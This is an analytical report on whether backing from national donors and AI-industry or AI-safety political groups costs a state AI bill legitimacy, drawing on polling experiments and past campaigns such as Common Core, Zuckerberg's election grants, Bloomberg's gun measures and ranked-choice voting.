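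None of these experiments told viewers where the donors lived, but another gave people information about competing candidates' finances, including where their donors lived. When people knew nothing else, they were less likely to choose a candidate whose average donation was high, whose donors were relatively concentrated, or who got most of their money from outside the state. When people also learned the candidates' party, ideology and experience, only out-of-state money still had a detectable effect.

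This is the most direct evidence that voters penalise outside money in itself, although it concerns gifts to candidates. In the same research, disclosure did not seem to change votes on ballot initiatives, apparently because people already had settled views on the issues, but Lesenyie's participants responded to the sponsor's name. The results may differ because people rely more on a sponsor when they know less about the subject. A frontier AI safety bill probably resembles Lesenyie's case at first, since few voters have a settled view on how quickly a developer should report an incident. Once party leaders take opposite sides, their positions could easily outweigh anything voters learn about donors.

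### Exposed front groups and misread endorsements

An opponent's accusation of deception can damage a sponsor more than a disclaimer does. Michael Pfau and colleagues tested this in 2007 with corporate front groups, whose names conceal the companies that pay for them. The groups' campaigns moved opinion in the company's favour as long as people did not know about the sponsor. When people learned that the campaign was intentionally misleading, it backfired on the company. Warning people beforehand, which psychologists call inoculation, also made them more resistant to the campaign.

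Most of the AI groups are not front groups in this sense, but some would lose more from exposure than others. Encode lobbies under its own name, so revealing its Washington address would not expose a deception. Build American AI faces a greater risk if people who believe they have joined a grassroots campaign learn that Leading the Future runs it. The super PACs on both sides run a similar risk, because viewers cannot tell from their names that the money comes from people with strong views about AI.

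Voters can also misunderstand a correct disclosure. David Broockman, Aaron Kaufman and Gabriel Lenz studied this in *Heuristic Projection*, using real interest groups and participants' actual representatives. For example, a voter who favours redistribution should approve of her representative less after learning that Americans for Prosperity, an economically conservative group, gave him a perfect rating. Across three studies, people in this position often assumed instead that both the group and their representative shared their views, and approved of the representative more.

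Voters could easily make this mistake with AI groups. A voter who wants strict rules could hear that Leading the Future supports a candidate and think the group wants to protect future generations. Disclosure would then help the candidate with a voter it should have driven away. An opponent who wants to damage the group's legitimacy therefore has to explain who funds it and what it wants, which takes more time than an advertisement's disclaimer allows.

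### What the name "Common Core" did to support

A policy's name can also become a source cue. In 2014 the journal *Education Next* asked a national sample about shared academic standards for schools and left out the name "Common Core" for a random part of it. Support was 68% without the name and 53% with it. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers without the name, but including it reduced support much more among Republicans. The Gates Foundation had paid for much of the standards' development and promotion, and by then conservatives were campaigning against the standards.

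The 15-point drop is larger than any loss of legitimacy in the advertising experiments, but donors can account for only part of it. The name also reminded people of the Obama administration, which had encouraged states to adopt the standards, and of new tests and unfamiliar homework. A parent who disliked the homework was objecting to the policy, not its backers. The drop is therefore better evidence of the most support a policy could lose in a national backlash than of the support it usually loses because of outside funding.

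No AI safety bill has a name that most voters would recognise, but opponents can still link a bill to a familiar one, for example by calling Utah's HB 286 a California bill. Researchers could measure the effect using *Education Next*'s method, reading the same summary to two random groups of Utahns and telling only one of them that California had passed a similar law. A third group could hear that national foundations fund the bill's supporters, which would separate hostility to California from hostility to donors.

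### What polls show about AI money

The polling firm Public First, which is unconnected with the nonprofit Public First Action, surveyed 2,035 adults for Politico from 11 to 14 April 2026. Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) reports that respondents who had to choose between hypothetical candidates were much less likely to pick one backed by a group that wanted looser AI rules than one backed by a group that wanted stricter rules.

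This is good evidence that stricter rules are popular, but it does not measure a legitimacy cost. A respondent who wants strict rules would choose the second candidate even if she did not care who paid for the campaign. To isolate the effect of the money, a pollster would have to hold the candidate's position constant and tell only a random half of the sample about the group's support.

Other answers in the poll suggest that both kinds of group start at a disadvantage with the public. Of the respondents, 41% thought special interest groups had too much influence over politics, 23% thought they had the right amount and 12% too little. In October, Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported a poll in which AI campaign money was more toxic to voters than money from AIPAC, the best-known pro-Israel lobby. That result reflects the views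 of people who had just heard about the money in a survey question, and most voters have not.

In the April poll, only 9% of people said they had heard of the AI group Leading the Future, and 3% had heard of Fairshake, its counterpart in the cryptocurrency industry. 48% had heard of the NRA and 36% of the Planned Parenthood Action Fund. When asked which interests were spending most on the midterms, 29% wrongly chose oil and gas, more than chose any other industry. Jim Renacci, a former Republican congressman from Ohio, told Politico that many people do not judge political money until they find out where it comes from.

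The 9% probably overstates how many people knew who was behind Leading the Future. People can know a group's name without knowing who funds it, and some respondents in any poll claim to recognise names they have never heard, although the 3% for Fairshake suggests this is rare. But the poll took place before much of the group's spending. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that by late June Leading the Future had raised over $100 million and become involved in nearly 30 races.

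### How much support for AI rules depends on the question

The public has much stronger views about AI than about AI groups. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), compared with 44% in Politico's April poll. Some of the 20-point difference may be a real change over the summer, but the pollsters may also have offered different answer choices. The difference is large enough to hide a donor penalty of a few points, so comparing polls taken at different times cannot reveal one.

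Voters may also support AI rules but oppose a state bill because they want the federal government to set those rules. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reported that 59% of Trump voters thought the federal government should set AI rules, while 24% preferred to leave them to the states. Among Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, 51% preferred federal rules and 27% state rules. A Utahn who opposes HB 286 for this reason is not objecting to the donors behind it, but her view helps Leading the Future, which wants one federal framework, even if she has never heard of the group.

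Advocates on both sides commission their own polls, and the wording can strongly affect the results. The best example is the polling on California's SB 1047 in 2024. Within a few months, three polls by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found between 59% and 70% support, while the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in support and 46% against. The Chamber told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency and could impose fines of tens of millions of dollars on small start-ups, and that some people expected companies to leave California.

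The Secure AI Project claimed 91% support among both Republicans and Democrats in Utah, but nearly everyone will agree that large companies should publish safety plans and protect children if the question mentions no cost and no opponent. The figure therefore shows that the sponsors had a good way to present the bill, but not how many people would still support it after hearing the White House's objections or would vote against a legislator who opposed it.

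In January 2026 the AI Policy Institute surveyed 2,830 likely voters about House races, enough to keep the margin of error near two points, but the questions could still have been slanted. The institute's *New Polling* (2026) also reported that 55% of voters in battleground Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its potential growth, while 19% were more excited. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, used the results to call for legislation.

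A better poll question includes the strongest opposing argument. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question said it might cost the United States its lead over China. This result is more useful to a legislator than the Utah figure because it tests an argument her opponents will make.

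Polls by news organisations show opinion leaning the same way as the advocates say it does. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll in which 77% of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. A legislator would therefore be mistaken to ignore the advocates' polls altogether, or to treat the 91% figure as a forecast.

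The reasoning about endorsements also applies to polls. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a bill is popular in her district. If an advocacy group can choose the wording and decide whether to publish, it might release a favourable poll for 90% of popular bills and 70% of unpopular ones. Its poll should then raise her estimate to only 56%. If an independent pollster would report majority support for 90% of popular bills and 20% of unpopular ones, a favourable poll from that pollster should raise her estimate to 82%.

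### How many people have to know

A group's backing cannot cost it support among people who do not know about the backing. The overall loss is therefore

loss = share of people who know × average loss of support among them.

If 9% of voters know of Leading the Future and its backing lowers a candidate's support among them by 10 percentage points, the candidate loses 0.09 × 10 = 0.9 points overall. Candidates backed by Public First Action would lose the same amount if that group were equally well known and equally unpopular.

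The assumed 10-point penalty is an average over people who may react in opposite ways. If two-thirds of those who know about the group lower their support by 20 points, and the other third misread the group's aims and raise their support by 10, the average is still a loss of 10 points. Opponents could increase the loss by clearly explaining the group's aims to people who already know about it. People who already know about obscure political committees tend to follow politics closely and have firm loyalties, so they may lower their support less than survey respondents who have just heard of the group.

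The table applies the formula to different levels of awareness, some of which come from Politico's poll figures for better-known groups. The figure for legislators is a guess.

| Who knows about the backing | Share who know | Loss if the penalty is 10 points | Loss if the penalty is 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters, at Leading the Future's level in April | 9% | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |
| Voters, at the Planned Parenthood Action Fund's level | 36% | 3.6 points | 1.4 points |
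| Voters, at the NRA's level | 48% | 4.8 points | 1.9 points |
| Legislators | 90% | 9 points | 3.6 points |

A group's advertisements can win more votes than awareness of its backing loses. If the advertisements raise a candidate's support by two points and the group's backing costs him 10 points among people who know about it, the advertisements still help him until 20% of voters know. National awareness figures can also be misleading, because groups concentrate their spending in a few places. Leading the Future could be unknown in most of the country but familiar to half the voters in a district where its advertisements run every evening. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat who wants AI regulation, told Politico that his party's best approach was "to make their spending an issue", which would raise awareness among the voters the group is trying to reach.

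Legislators are much more likely than voters to know who is behind a bill. Lobbyists visit them, opponents send them newspaper articles about the other side's donors, and members discuss both with their colleagues. In Utah's 75-member House, if 90% of members knew who was behind a bill and were 10 points less likely to vote for it as a result, the bill would lose about seven votes, even if almost no voters had heard of the group. But legislators also know more about the bill, its author and their party's position, and in the experiment on candidates' finances, most of the donor penalties disappeared once people had that kind of information. With a four-point penalty, about the size of the party effect that Pereira found in local officials' clicks, the bill would lose two or three votes.

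A legislator may also worry about what voters could learn later. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a primary opponent will attack her for working with a billionaire's group, and that the attack would reach half the voters and lower her support among them by 10 points. She would lose five points overall if the attack came, so her expected loss is one point. She can ignore that in a safe seat, but in a close primary she may decide that the bill isn't worth the risk. The bill would then lose her vote because of its backers, even though a poll would find that hardly any of her constituents knew who they were.

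## Backlash to national donors in education, elections, guns and health

Conservatives turned against school standards that the Gates Foundation had paid for, and Maine voters rejected a gun law that Michael Bloomberg's money had put on the ballot. A legislator who worries that voters will punish her for a bill's backers could cite both cases, but people remember them as backlashes because the campaigns failed. If opponents attack the donors in 100 campaigns and 30 lose, someone who studies only those 30 will find an attack on donors before every defeat and miss the 70 campaigns that survived the same attack.

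A fairer assessment compares the failures with similarly funded campaigns that won. Maine's failed gun measure, for example, was unusual. Fortune (2016) reported that over the previous 40 years voters had approved six of nine state ballot measures to restrict guns. In 2016 they approved three of four, according to Moms Demand Action's *In Night of Electoral Surprises, Gun Safety Ballot Measures Prevail* (2016).

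Most of the campaigns below were ballot measures, so they show how voters respond when national money backs a proposal. State AI bills need legislators' votes, so what legislators did before and after each ballot vote matters as much as the result.

### Common Core and the Gates Foundation

Common Core is a set of standards for what pupils should learn in English and mathematics each school year. In 2008 Gene Wilhoit, who led the national council of state school chiefs, and David Coleman, another early advocate, asked Bill Gates for money to develop and promote the idea, according to Walsh (2014) in *The Washington Post's 'Tense' Talk With Bill Gates on Common Core*. Gates agreed some weeks later. Layton's *How Bill Gates Pulled Off the Swift Common Core Revolution* reported that his foundation spent more than $200 million and used part of it to build political support in the states. Both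 big teachers' unions and the US Chamber of Commerce, which often disagree, took Gates money and backed the standards, so a legislator who counted their endorsements as independent would have put too much confidence in them.

The Common Core standards came out in June 2010, and 45 states adopted them. The Obama administration encouraged adoption by favouring states with such standards when it awarded more than $4 billion in competitive grants. In many states an appointed board made the decision. A Gallup poll in 2013 found that most Americans had never heard of the standards.

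New tests brought the Common Core standards to parents' attention. Conservatives called the standards a federal takeover, and some teachers objected to the tests. Indiana withdrew in the spring of 2014. South Carolina's governor signed a repeal on 30 May, and Oklahoma dropped the standards a week later, leaving 42 states that still used them, according to WGBH's *Tough Week for the Common Core* (2014). Other states, including Florida, kept most of the content under a new name.

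Layton's detailed account of Gates's role appeared on 8 June, after all three repeals, so it cannot have caused them. Activists had complained about Gates earlier, but his money had supported the standards everywhere, and the three states that left first all had Republican governors. Gates's involvement alone does not explain why those states left and Massachusetts stayed, and hostility to the Obama administration explains more of the difference.

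The renamings are better evidence of lost legitimacy. A state that objected to the content would have rewritten it, at a cost that WGBH put at tens of millions of dollars for each state that withdrew. A state that changed only the name was responding to what the name had come to stand for, as respondents did in the polling experiment that dropped the words "Common Core". As in that experiment, Gates can account for only part of the loss.

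Bellwether, an education consultancy, noted in 2014 that both supporters and opponents of the standards had money behind them. The opposition had begun as a scattered, unorganised movement but had since become organised, though it probably had less money than the supporters.

Research on education philanthropy suggests that how a donor works can cause trouble, regardless of who the donor is. For *Policy Patrons* (2016), Megan Tompkins-Stange interviewed insiders at four foundations. The Gates and Broad foundations tended to set the goal, rely on experts and manage grantees closely, while the Ford and Kellogg foundations left more decisions to community groups. In *Follow the Money* (2013), Sarah Reckhow compared foundation-backed school reforms in New York, where the mayor controlled the schools, with those in Los Angeles, where foundations worked through networks of charter schools. New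 York moved faster, but its reforms depended on the fortunes of one mayor. The slower reforms in Los Angeles built more grassroots support.

Common Core resembled New York. The money and federal grants quickly persuaded a small number of officials, so few parents or teachers had a reason to defend the standards when the attacks began. An AI bill that passes at the end of a 45-day session could be vulnerable in the same way, because few people had supported it. A campaign with purely local funding could have the same weakness.

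### Mark Zuckerberg's grants to election offices

In autumn 2020 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, and his wife Priscilla Chan gave about $350 million to the Center for Tech and Civic Life (CTCL), a Chicago nonprofit. The CTCL offered grants to every local government that ran elections, to help with the extra work of voting in a pandemic, and funded every eligible applicant. More than 2,500 offices received money, according to Movement Advancement Project's *Bans on Private Funding of Election Offices*. The typical county grant was about 81 cents per voting-age resident, roughly a tenth of what local governments normally spend on an election.

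Critics said the grants had helped Joe Biden. Scott Walter, who runs the conservative Capital Research Center, told Congress that places Biden won had received 90% of the CTCL's grants in Wisconsin and 86% in Michigan. Walter (2024) also gave shares of 83% for Pennsylvania and 75% for Arizona. These shares don't show whether the grants changed the result. The Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty's *Finger on the Scale* (2021) linked the grants in Wisconsin to higher turnout for Biden, with no matching rise for Donald Trump.

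Lal and Thompson (2024), in *Did private election administration funding advantage Democrats in 2020?*, tested that claim and confirmed that Democratic areas were more likely to get money. About 65% of the counties where Hillary Clinton had won three-quarters of the vote in 2016 received a grant, against 30% of the counties where Trump had won that share. Since the CTCL turned down no eligible applicant, the gap came from which counties applied. Funded and unfunded counties therefore differed before any money arrived, so simply comparing them would be misleading.

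Lal and Thompson therefore used synthetic control, comparing funded counties with weighted combinations of unfunded counties whose turnout and voting had followed the same path before 2020. They treated any gap that opened in 2020 as the effect of the grants. Their estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.36 percentage points for the Democratic vote share and from 0.03 to 0.14 points for turnout, and they could rule out effects above 0.58 points on the vote share. A separate analysis of Wisconsin's municipalities also found no substantial effect, contrary to the Wisconsin institute's claim. When Lal and Thompson removed the average effect from the 2020 results, Biden still won.

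They also worked through an example to show why the effect should be small. Suppose a county has two polling places with equal numbers of voters, one of them 75% Democratic and the other 25%. The county uses its grant to hire staff for the Democratic one only, and waiting times there fall by ten minutes. Earlier research suggests that an hour's wait cuts turnout by about one point, so ten minutes is worth about 0.17 points at that polling place, or 0.085 points across the county. Since the extra voters are three-quarters Democratic in a county that is evenly split, the Democratic share rises by

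0.085 × (0.75 − 0.50) ≈ 0.021 points.

Legislators had acted long before this study appeared. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, reported that at least ten Republican-controlled states had banned or limited private money for election administration, while Democratic governors, including North Carolina's, had vetoed similar bills. Lal and Thompson counted 24 states with such laws. Movement Advancement Project now lists 21 states and the District of Columbia as having no ban.

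This is the clearest of these cases of a reaction to a donor. The laws followed the grants and covered the same kind of gift, and their supporters talked openly about "Zuck Bucks". The charge that the money had swung the election was probably wrong, but the laws passed anyway, which shows that even an inaccurate accusation can harm a donor.

Partisanship still decided where the reaction became law. If distrust of billionaires had been the main cause, Democratic states would presumably have passed similar laws, since their voters dislike rich donors too. Some people also object to private funding of election offices on policy grounds, whoever the donor is. Michigan voters approved a constitutional amendment in 2022 that protects such grants, while Wisconsin voters approved one in 2024 that bans them. Michigan's amendment also expanded early voting, so its approval is weak evidence of what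 voters thought of Zuckerberg.

The bans only stopped donors from funding the work of public offices. Donors could still lobby legislatures and fund campaigns. A state that reacted to AI donors in the same way might forbid a foundation to pay for staff in a new AI office, but that would not stop Encode or Build American AI from promoting or opposing a bill.

### Michael Bloomberg's background checks

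Federal law requires licensed gun dealers to check buyers' criminal records but does not cover most private sales. In 2013 legislatures in Maine and Nevada passed bills to extend the checks, and Republican governors vetoed both, Fortune reported. Everytown for Gun Safety, the national group Bloomberg founded, then helped put similar measures on both states' ballots in November 2016. In 2025 gun control groups returned to Maine with a proposal for a "red flag" law, which would let relatives ask a judge to take guns from a dangerous person.

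| | Maine, background checks, 2016 | Nevada, background checks, 2016 | Maine, red flag law, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money in favour | $7.3 million | $19.8 million | $1.1 million |
| Money against | $1.3 million | $6.7 million | $0.1 million |
| Largest donor in favour | Everytown, 72% | Everytown, 76% | A national advocacy nonprofit, about 9% |
| NRA's share of the money against | About 92% | 99.7% | None |
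| Vote in favour | 48.2% | 50.45% | 62.9% |

The 2016 figures come from Ballotpedia's *Maine Background Checks for Gun Sales, Question 3 (2016)* and *Nevada Background Checks for Gun Purchases, Question 1 (2016)*. The 2025 figures come from Ballotpedia's *Contributions to Maine ballot measure campaigns* and the Maine Secretary of State's *Official Results of November 2025 Referendum Election* (2025). The largest donor's share for 2025 is based on contributions up to the end of September.

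Opponents of Maine's 2016 ballot measure to expand gun background checks focused their campaign on Bloomberg. The NRA named its campaign committee "Don't NYC My Maine Gun Rights", and Jeff McCabe, the Democratic majority leader in the state House, complained that Bloomberg's allies were buying themselves a ballot question. Support fell from 66% in March to 61% in September and 52% in late October, and the measure lost by 3.6 points. Bangor Daily News' *Maine rejects expanded gun background checks in rebuke to Bloomberg* (2016) quoted David Trahan, leader of the Sportsman's Alliance of Maine, who credited "ragtag volunteers" with the win. The opposition did have volunteers, but about nine-tenths of its money came from the NRA, which was also an outside group.

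Trahan himself gave a different reason for the result, telling Maine Public Radio, according to TIME, that a differently drafted measure would have met much less opposition. The text covered gun loans as well as sales, and opponents pointed out that its hunting exception would not let someone lend a neighbour a rifle at home for the next morning's hunt. Several sheriffs also campaigned against it. Maine had one of the country's lowest rates of gun use in crimes, so many voters saw little need for the law. Support ranged from 64% in Portland's county to 27% in rural Piscataquis County, although voters in both had heard about the same donor.

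Bloomberg's money may still have reduced support for the measure slightly. The measure would have passed if two voters in every hundred had switched sides, and an attack as prominent as the NRA's could have moved that many. But it would be a mistake to attribute the whole 18-point fall since March to that attack. Support also fell in Nevada, from about 61% in polls to 50.45% on election day, though the measure there passed by 9,899 votes.

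Nevada's measure required dealers to check private gun sales through the FBI's database and barred them from using the state's records system, which handled all other gun sales. After the vote, the FBI refused to run the checks. In December 2016 the attorney general, Adam Laxalt, a Republican who had appeared in an advertisement against the measure, declared it unenforceable. He later blamed "out-of-state activists" who had not bothered to learn Nevada law or the FBI's practice, according to The Nevada Independent's *The legal fight behind Nevada's stalled universal gun background check initiative*. The head of the state's NRA affiliate said the drafters had chosen the federal system so that voters would see no cost to the state budget.

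The measure's supporters sued in October 2017. A judge dismissed the case the following August and called the law "unenforceable as written". The Nevada Attorney General's Office welcomed the ruling and repeated the phrase in *Attorney General Laxalt Issues Statement Following Court Decision Dismissing Background Check Lawsuit* (2018). Voters then elected a Democratic governor and attorney general. In February 2019 the new legislature moved the checks to the state's own system with no Republican votes, and the governor signed the bill four days after its introduction. It took effect in January 2020, more than three years after voters approved the measure.

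Laxalt's complaint had some merit. Outsiders may know less about how a state works, and here the drafting gave an unfriendly official a legal reason to do nothing. But the law was repaired quickly in 2019, which suggests that the delay lasted so long because the officials in charge opposed the policy. A national group that sends the same AI bill to several states runs the same drafting risk whenever the text assumes an office or procedure that a state lacks. A local lawyer can remove that risk without changing who pays for the campaign.

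Maine's 2025 vote is the best available comparison, because it was on the same subject in the same state and national groups again supplied money. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Mainers pass Question 2, enacting red-flag gun law* (2025) described a campaign that local advocates led with help from national organisations. The Democratic governor, Janet Mills, and the Sportsman's Alliance opposed the measure, and opponents complained afterwards that out-of-state groups had outspent them. Supporters had about eight times as much money as opponents, a bigger ratio than in 2016, and won by more than 25 points.

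Other circumstances had also changed. A gunman had killed 18 people in Lewiston, Maine, in October 2023, despite warnings about his behaviour. The NRA gave nothing to the opposition, and the campaign had no single famous donor. These differences occurred together, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most. It does show that voters in a state known for a backlash against national gun money later accepted such money. The law took effect in February 2026.

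On the same ballot, Maine voters rejected a proposal to require photo identification at the polls, by 64% to 36%. The proposal would also have cut two days of absentee voting and limited drop boxes. The Republican State Leadership Committee, a national group, had supplied 83% of the supporters' money by the end of September, according to Ballotpedia's *Maine ballot initiative campaigns raise $3.3 million ahead of Nov. 2025 election* (2025). Opponents raised more than three times as much as supporters, and their largest donor was an arm of the national Democratic Governors Association. The measure's contents and the opponents' larger budget explain the defeat at least as well as a backlash against national donors does.

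### Ranked-choice voting in 2024

Under ranked-choice voting, voters list candidates in order of preference. If nobody wins a majority, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and transfer each of those ballots to the voter's next choice, repeating this until someone has a majority. In 2024 reformers in several states proposed combining ranked-choice voting with an open primary, in which candidates of all parties compete on one ballot and the top four or five advance to the general election.

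In 2024, voters in eight states, including conservative Idaho and South Dakota and liberal Oregon, rejected ranked-choice voting, open primaries or both, despite a great deal of national money behind the campaigns for them. Supporters raised about $110 million, far more than their opponents, according to the Associated Press analysis in ABC News' *Voters rejected historic election reforms across the US*. Unite America, a Denver group that wants to end party primaries, spent about $70 million that year. In Oregon, the public broadcaster OPB (2024) counted more than $3.4 million from out-of-state groups.

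The best evidence that the funding itself hurt comes from Colorado. Supporters of a ranked-choice voting measure there raised $15 million, some of it from out-of-state billionaires, according to Brookings' *The future of the instant runoff election reform* (2024). A poll for the campaign put support at 64% around the end of August, but the measure got 46.5% in November. Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator who had co-sponsored a national bill for ranked-choice voting, opposed the measure and complained of a "one-sided barrage" of advertisements. His opposition comes close to a legitimacy cost because he had favoured the policy and mentioned the money. However, he also called the proposal an untested experiment, and his party's state organisation opposed it.

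An exit poll of 600 Colorado voters, which the Mellman Group ran for Unite America, asked those who had voted no how important various reasons were. Confusion came first, at 46%. Another 37% said that the measure would impose a Californian system on Colorado, and 36% said that out-of-state billionaires were bankrolling it. The last group made up about

0.36 × 53.5% ≈ 19% of all voters.

The measure lost by seven points, so it would have passed if 3.5% of all voters had switched, or roughly one in five of those who objected to the billionaires. That objection may have changed that many votes, but the poll cannot show whether it did. Respondents could choose several reasons, and people who had already decided to vote no would readily agree with a criticism a pollster read to them.

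The same firm's polls in other states give less support to a donor backlash. Billionaires are not among the leading reasons Brookings lists for Idaho, Montana or Nevada. Voters there talked about confusion, the principle of one person, one vote, and either California or liberal Democrats. Brookings still presents large out-of-state funding as a general reason for the 2024 defeats and advises reformers to seek smaller and more local donors. The advice may be sound, but the exit polls support it mainly in Colorado.

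Montana split the reform into two measures. The same coalition promoted both, and the same voters decided them on the same day. The open primary got 49% and the measure that would have led to instant runoffs got 40%. Because both measures had the same donors, the nine-point gap must come from what voters thought each measure would do, or from how clearly they understood it.

Party opposition also mattered. The reforms threatened whichever party dominated a state. Republican leaders opposed them in Idaho, where the reform got only 30% of the vote although its supporters outspent opponents by about thirteen to one. Democrats opposed them in Colorado, and both parties did in Nevada, where opponents spent more than $12 million. Nevada's voters had approved the same kind of measure in 2022, when it also had national backing, so the donors being from out of state cannot easily explain why they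 changed their minds. In Washington, D.C., voters approved ranked-choice voting despite the local Democratic Party's opposition, Pluribus News reported.

Alaska kept ranked-choice voting on the same day that voters elsewhere rejected it. A proposal to repeal it failed by 743 votes out of more than 321,000, according to the Alaska Lieutenant Governor's Office's *Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom Announces Completion of Ballot Measure 2 Recount* (2024). National reform groups had paid for most of the campaign to keep the system, whose in-state supporters included the Alaska Federation of Natives and Cathy Giessel, the Republican leader of the state senate. A second repeal attempt in November 2026 lost by about seven points, according to Percival's *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (2026).

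In the 2026 campaign, the side defending the system turned the usual accusation about outside money against the repeal side. No On 2, the campaign to keep the system, told voters that "outside billionaires" wanted to bring back secret money. *What to know about Alaska's Ballot Measure 2* (Ruskin, 2026) explains that the repeal would also have removed a rule that makes political groups disclose the original source of their money. By then No On 2 was the better-funded side. It spent $2.09 million in about ten days in October, against $242,000 by the main repeal group, according to Alaska News' *No on 2 spends $2.1 million in about 10 days* (2026). A campaign with national money can apparently attack outside donors and win, at least when it can point to a rule that exposes them.

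The reformers also had an easier task in Alaska. Unsure voters could vote no, which meant keeping ranked-choice voting in Alaska but rejecting it in Colorado. Uncertainty like this causes many measures to lose support during a campaign, whoever funds them. John Opdycke, who runs the advocacy group Open Primaries, also told the Associated Press that some of the 2024 campaigns had relied on advertising before they had enough grassroots support. His explanation resembles Reckhow's account of New York's schools.

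### Medicaid expansion and the Fairness Project

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. President Obama's Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered states federal money to extend it to adults earning up to 138% of the poverty line, but many Republican states refused. A Californian health workers' union founded the Fairness Project in 2015, and the group has since helped to pay for ballot campaigns for expansion in those states. It should be an easy target because it is national, was founded by a Californian union and supports a Democratic president's law.

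Its campaigns have nonetheless won in seven states, most of them firmly Republican.

| State and year | Vote in favour | What state officials did next |
|---|---|---|
| Maine, 2017 | 59% | The Republican governor refused to carry it out, and his Democratic successor did so in 2019 |
| Utah, 2018 | 53% | Legislators replaced it with a narrower programme, and full expansion followed in 2020 |
| Idaho, 2018 | 61% | Legislators added a work requirement, which stalled without federal approval |
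| Nebraska, 2018 | 54% | Officials delayed coverage until October 2020 |
| Oklahoma, 2020 | 50.5% | Coverage began in July 2021 |
| Missouri, 2020 | 53% | Legislators refused to fund it until the state's highest court ruled against them |
| South Dakota, 2022 | 56% | Legislators had tried to raise the required vote to 60% beforehand, and voters refused |

The measures may have won by less because their funder, the Fairness Project, was a national group. Oklahoma's, for example, might have won 53% instead of 50.5% with purely local funding. But any lost votes were too few to change the result in these states, and some of the measures might never have reached the ballot without the national money.

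The legislatures would probably have put up the same resistance to a local sponsor. They had refused to expand Medicaid for years before the Fairness Project took an interest in their states, and they gave the same reasons before and after, chiefly cost and opposition to the Affordable Care Act. Some legislators did complain about out-of-state money, but opponents of a policy usually keep opposing it after they lose a vote.

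Utah is especially relevant because of HB 286. In November 2018 its voters approved a national group's proposal even though it raised the sales tax, and legislators cut the proposal back within about three months. Only legislators vote on an AI bill, so its supporters cannot use voters' willingness to accept outside help in the same way. A favorable poll can show legislators what voters think, but unlike a ballot measure it does not oblige them to act.

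### Marsy's Law and its billionaire

Marsy's Law comes closest to a controlled test of one rich donor's influence, because almost all the money behind it came from Henry Nicholas, co-founder of the chip company Broadcom. He named it after his sister Marsalee, whose former boyfriend murdered her in 1983. It adds rights for crime victims to a state's constitution, such as notice of court hearings and a chance to speak at them.

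California's voters approved the first version in 2008. By the end of 2020, voters in 13 more states had approved similar texts, usually by large margins, including 83% in Ohio in 2017 and 62% in Florida in 2018. Nicholas's organisation supplied the texts and paid for the campaigns, which therefore combined concentrated philanthropy, a model text and an out-of-state billionaire. Opponents, mostly civil liberties groups and defence lawyers, often mentioned him, but they had little money for campaigning.

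Problems with the text emerged later. Some police officers who had shot people claimed to be victims and used the law to keep their names secret. South Dakota's counties found the duty to notify victims expensive, and voters there approved a narrower version in 2018. Courts in Montana and Pennsylvania struck the measure down because it combined several constitutional changes in one vote. Kentucky's highest court voided the first vote there over the ballot wording, and voters approved the measure again in 2020. As in Nevada, a text written elsewhere fitted badly with some states' rules, but the courts' objections would have applied equally to one written locally.

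Legislators were harder to convince than voters. New Hampshire's House overwhelmingly rejected Marsy's Law in 2018, after a long debate in which opponents brought up the Californian billionaire backing it as well as the rights of defendants. This difference is consistent with a donor penalty, because legislators know more than voters about who is behind a proposal. But legislators also had months to study the text, while voters saw a short summary on the ballot, so closer reading could explain the difference too.

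### What the successful campaigns had in common

People who advise national groups often recommend local spokespeople, a simple benefit and a cause that is not tied to one party. The table compares five of the campaigns with that advice. The descriptions involve some judgement, and five cases are too few to establish a rule.

| Campaign | Local spokespeople | What it offered | Position of the state's politicians | Vote in favour |
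|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, ranked-choice voting and open primary, 2024 | Former Republican officials, a teachers' association | A new way of voting | Republican leaders opposed it | 30% |
| Maine, background checks, 2016 | Police chiefs, a murder victim's parents | Checks on private gun sales and loans, with many exceptions | The Republican governor opposed it | 48% |
| Idaho, Medicaid expansion, 2018 | Local volunteers | Health insurance for low-paid workers | Republicans divided, with the governor in favour | 61% |
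| Maine, red flag law, 2025 | Survivors of a shooting, a former state public safety chief | A way for families to have a dangerous relative disarmed | The Democratic governor opposed it | 63% |
| Ohio, Marsy's Law, 2017 | Crime victims and their families | Rights for victims | Support in both parties | 83% |

Every campaign in the table had local spokespeople, so having them does not distinguish the winners from the losers. For example, Reclaim Idaho, a volunteer group that began in the state, organised the signature drive for Medicaid expansion in 2018 and was a leading member of the coalition behind ranked-choice voting in 2024. National groups paid for much of both campaigns. The Medicaid proposal received 61% of the vote and the ranked-choice proposal received 30%.

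Campaigns do better when they offer a simple benefit. Each of the three winners offered something a voter could explain in a sentence and imagine her own family needing. Maine's background checks sounded simple too, but opponents turned the campaign into an argument about which loans of a rifle would be crimes. The pattern may partly be hindsight, since people tend to call a popular law simple after it wins.

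It helps a cause to be nonpartisan, but partisan causes can also win. Medicaid expansion was among the most partisan subjects in American politics and still won in Republican states. Ranked-choice voting belonged to neither party and lost, partly because the dominant party in each state stood to lose from it. Whether a cause is partisan seems to matter less than whether the local politicians in power unite to fight it hard. Idaho's Republicans split over Medicaid expansion but united against ranked-choice voting.

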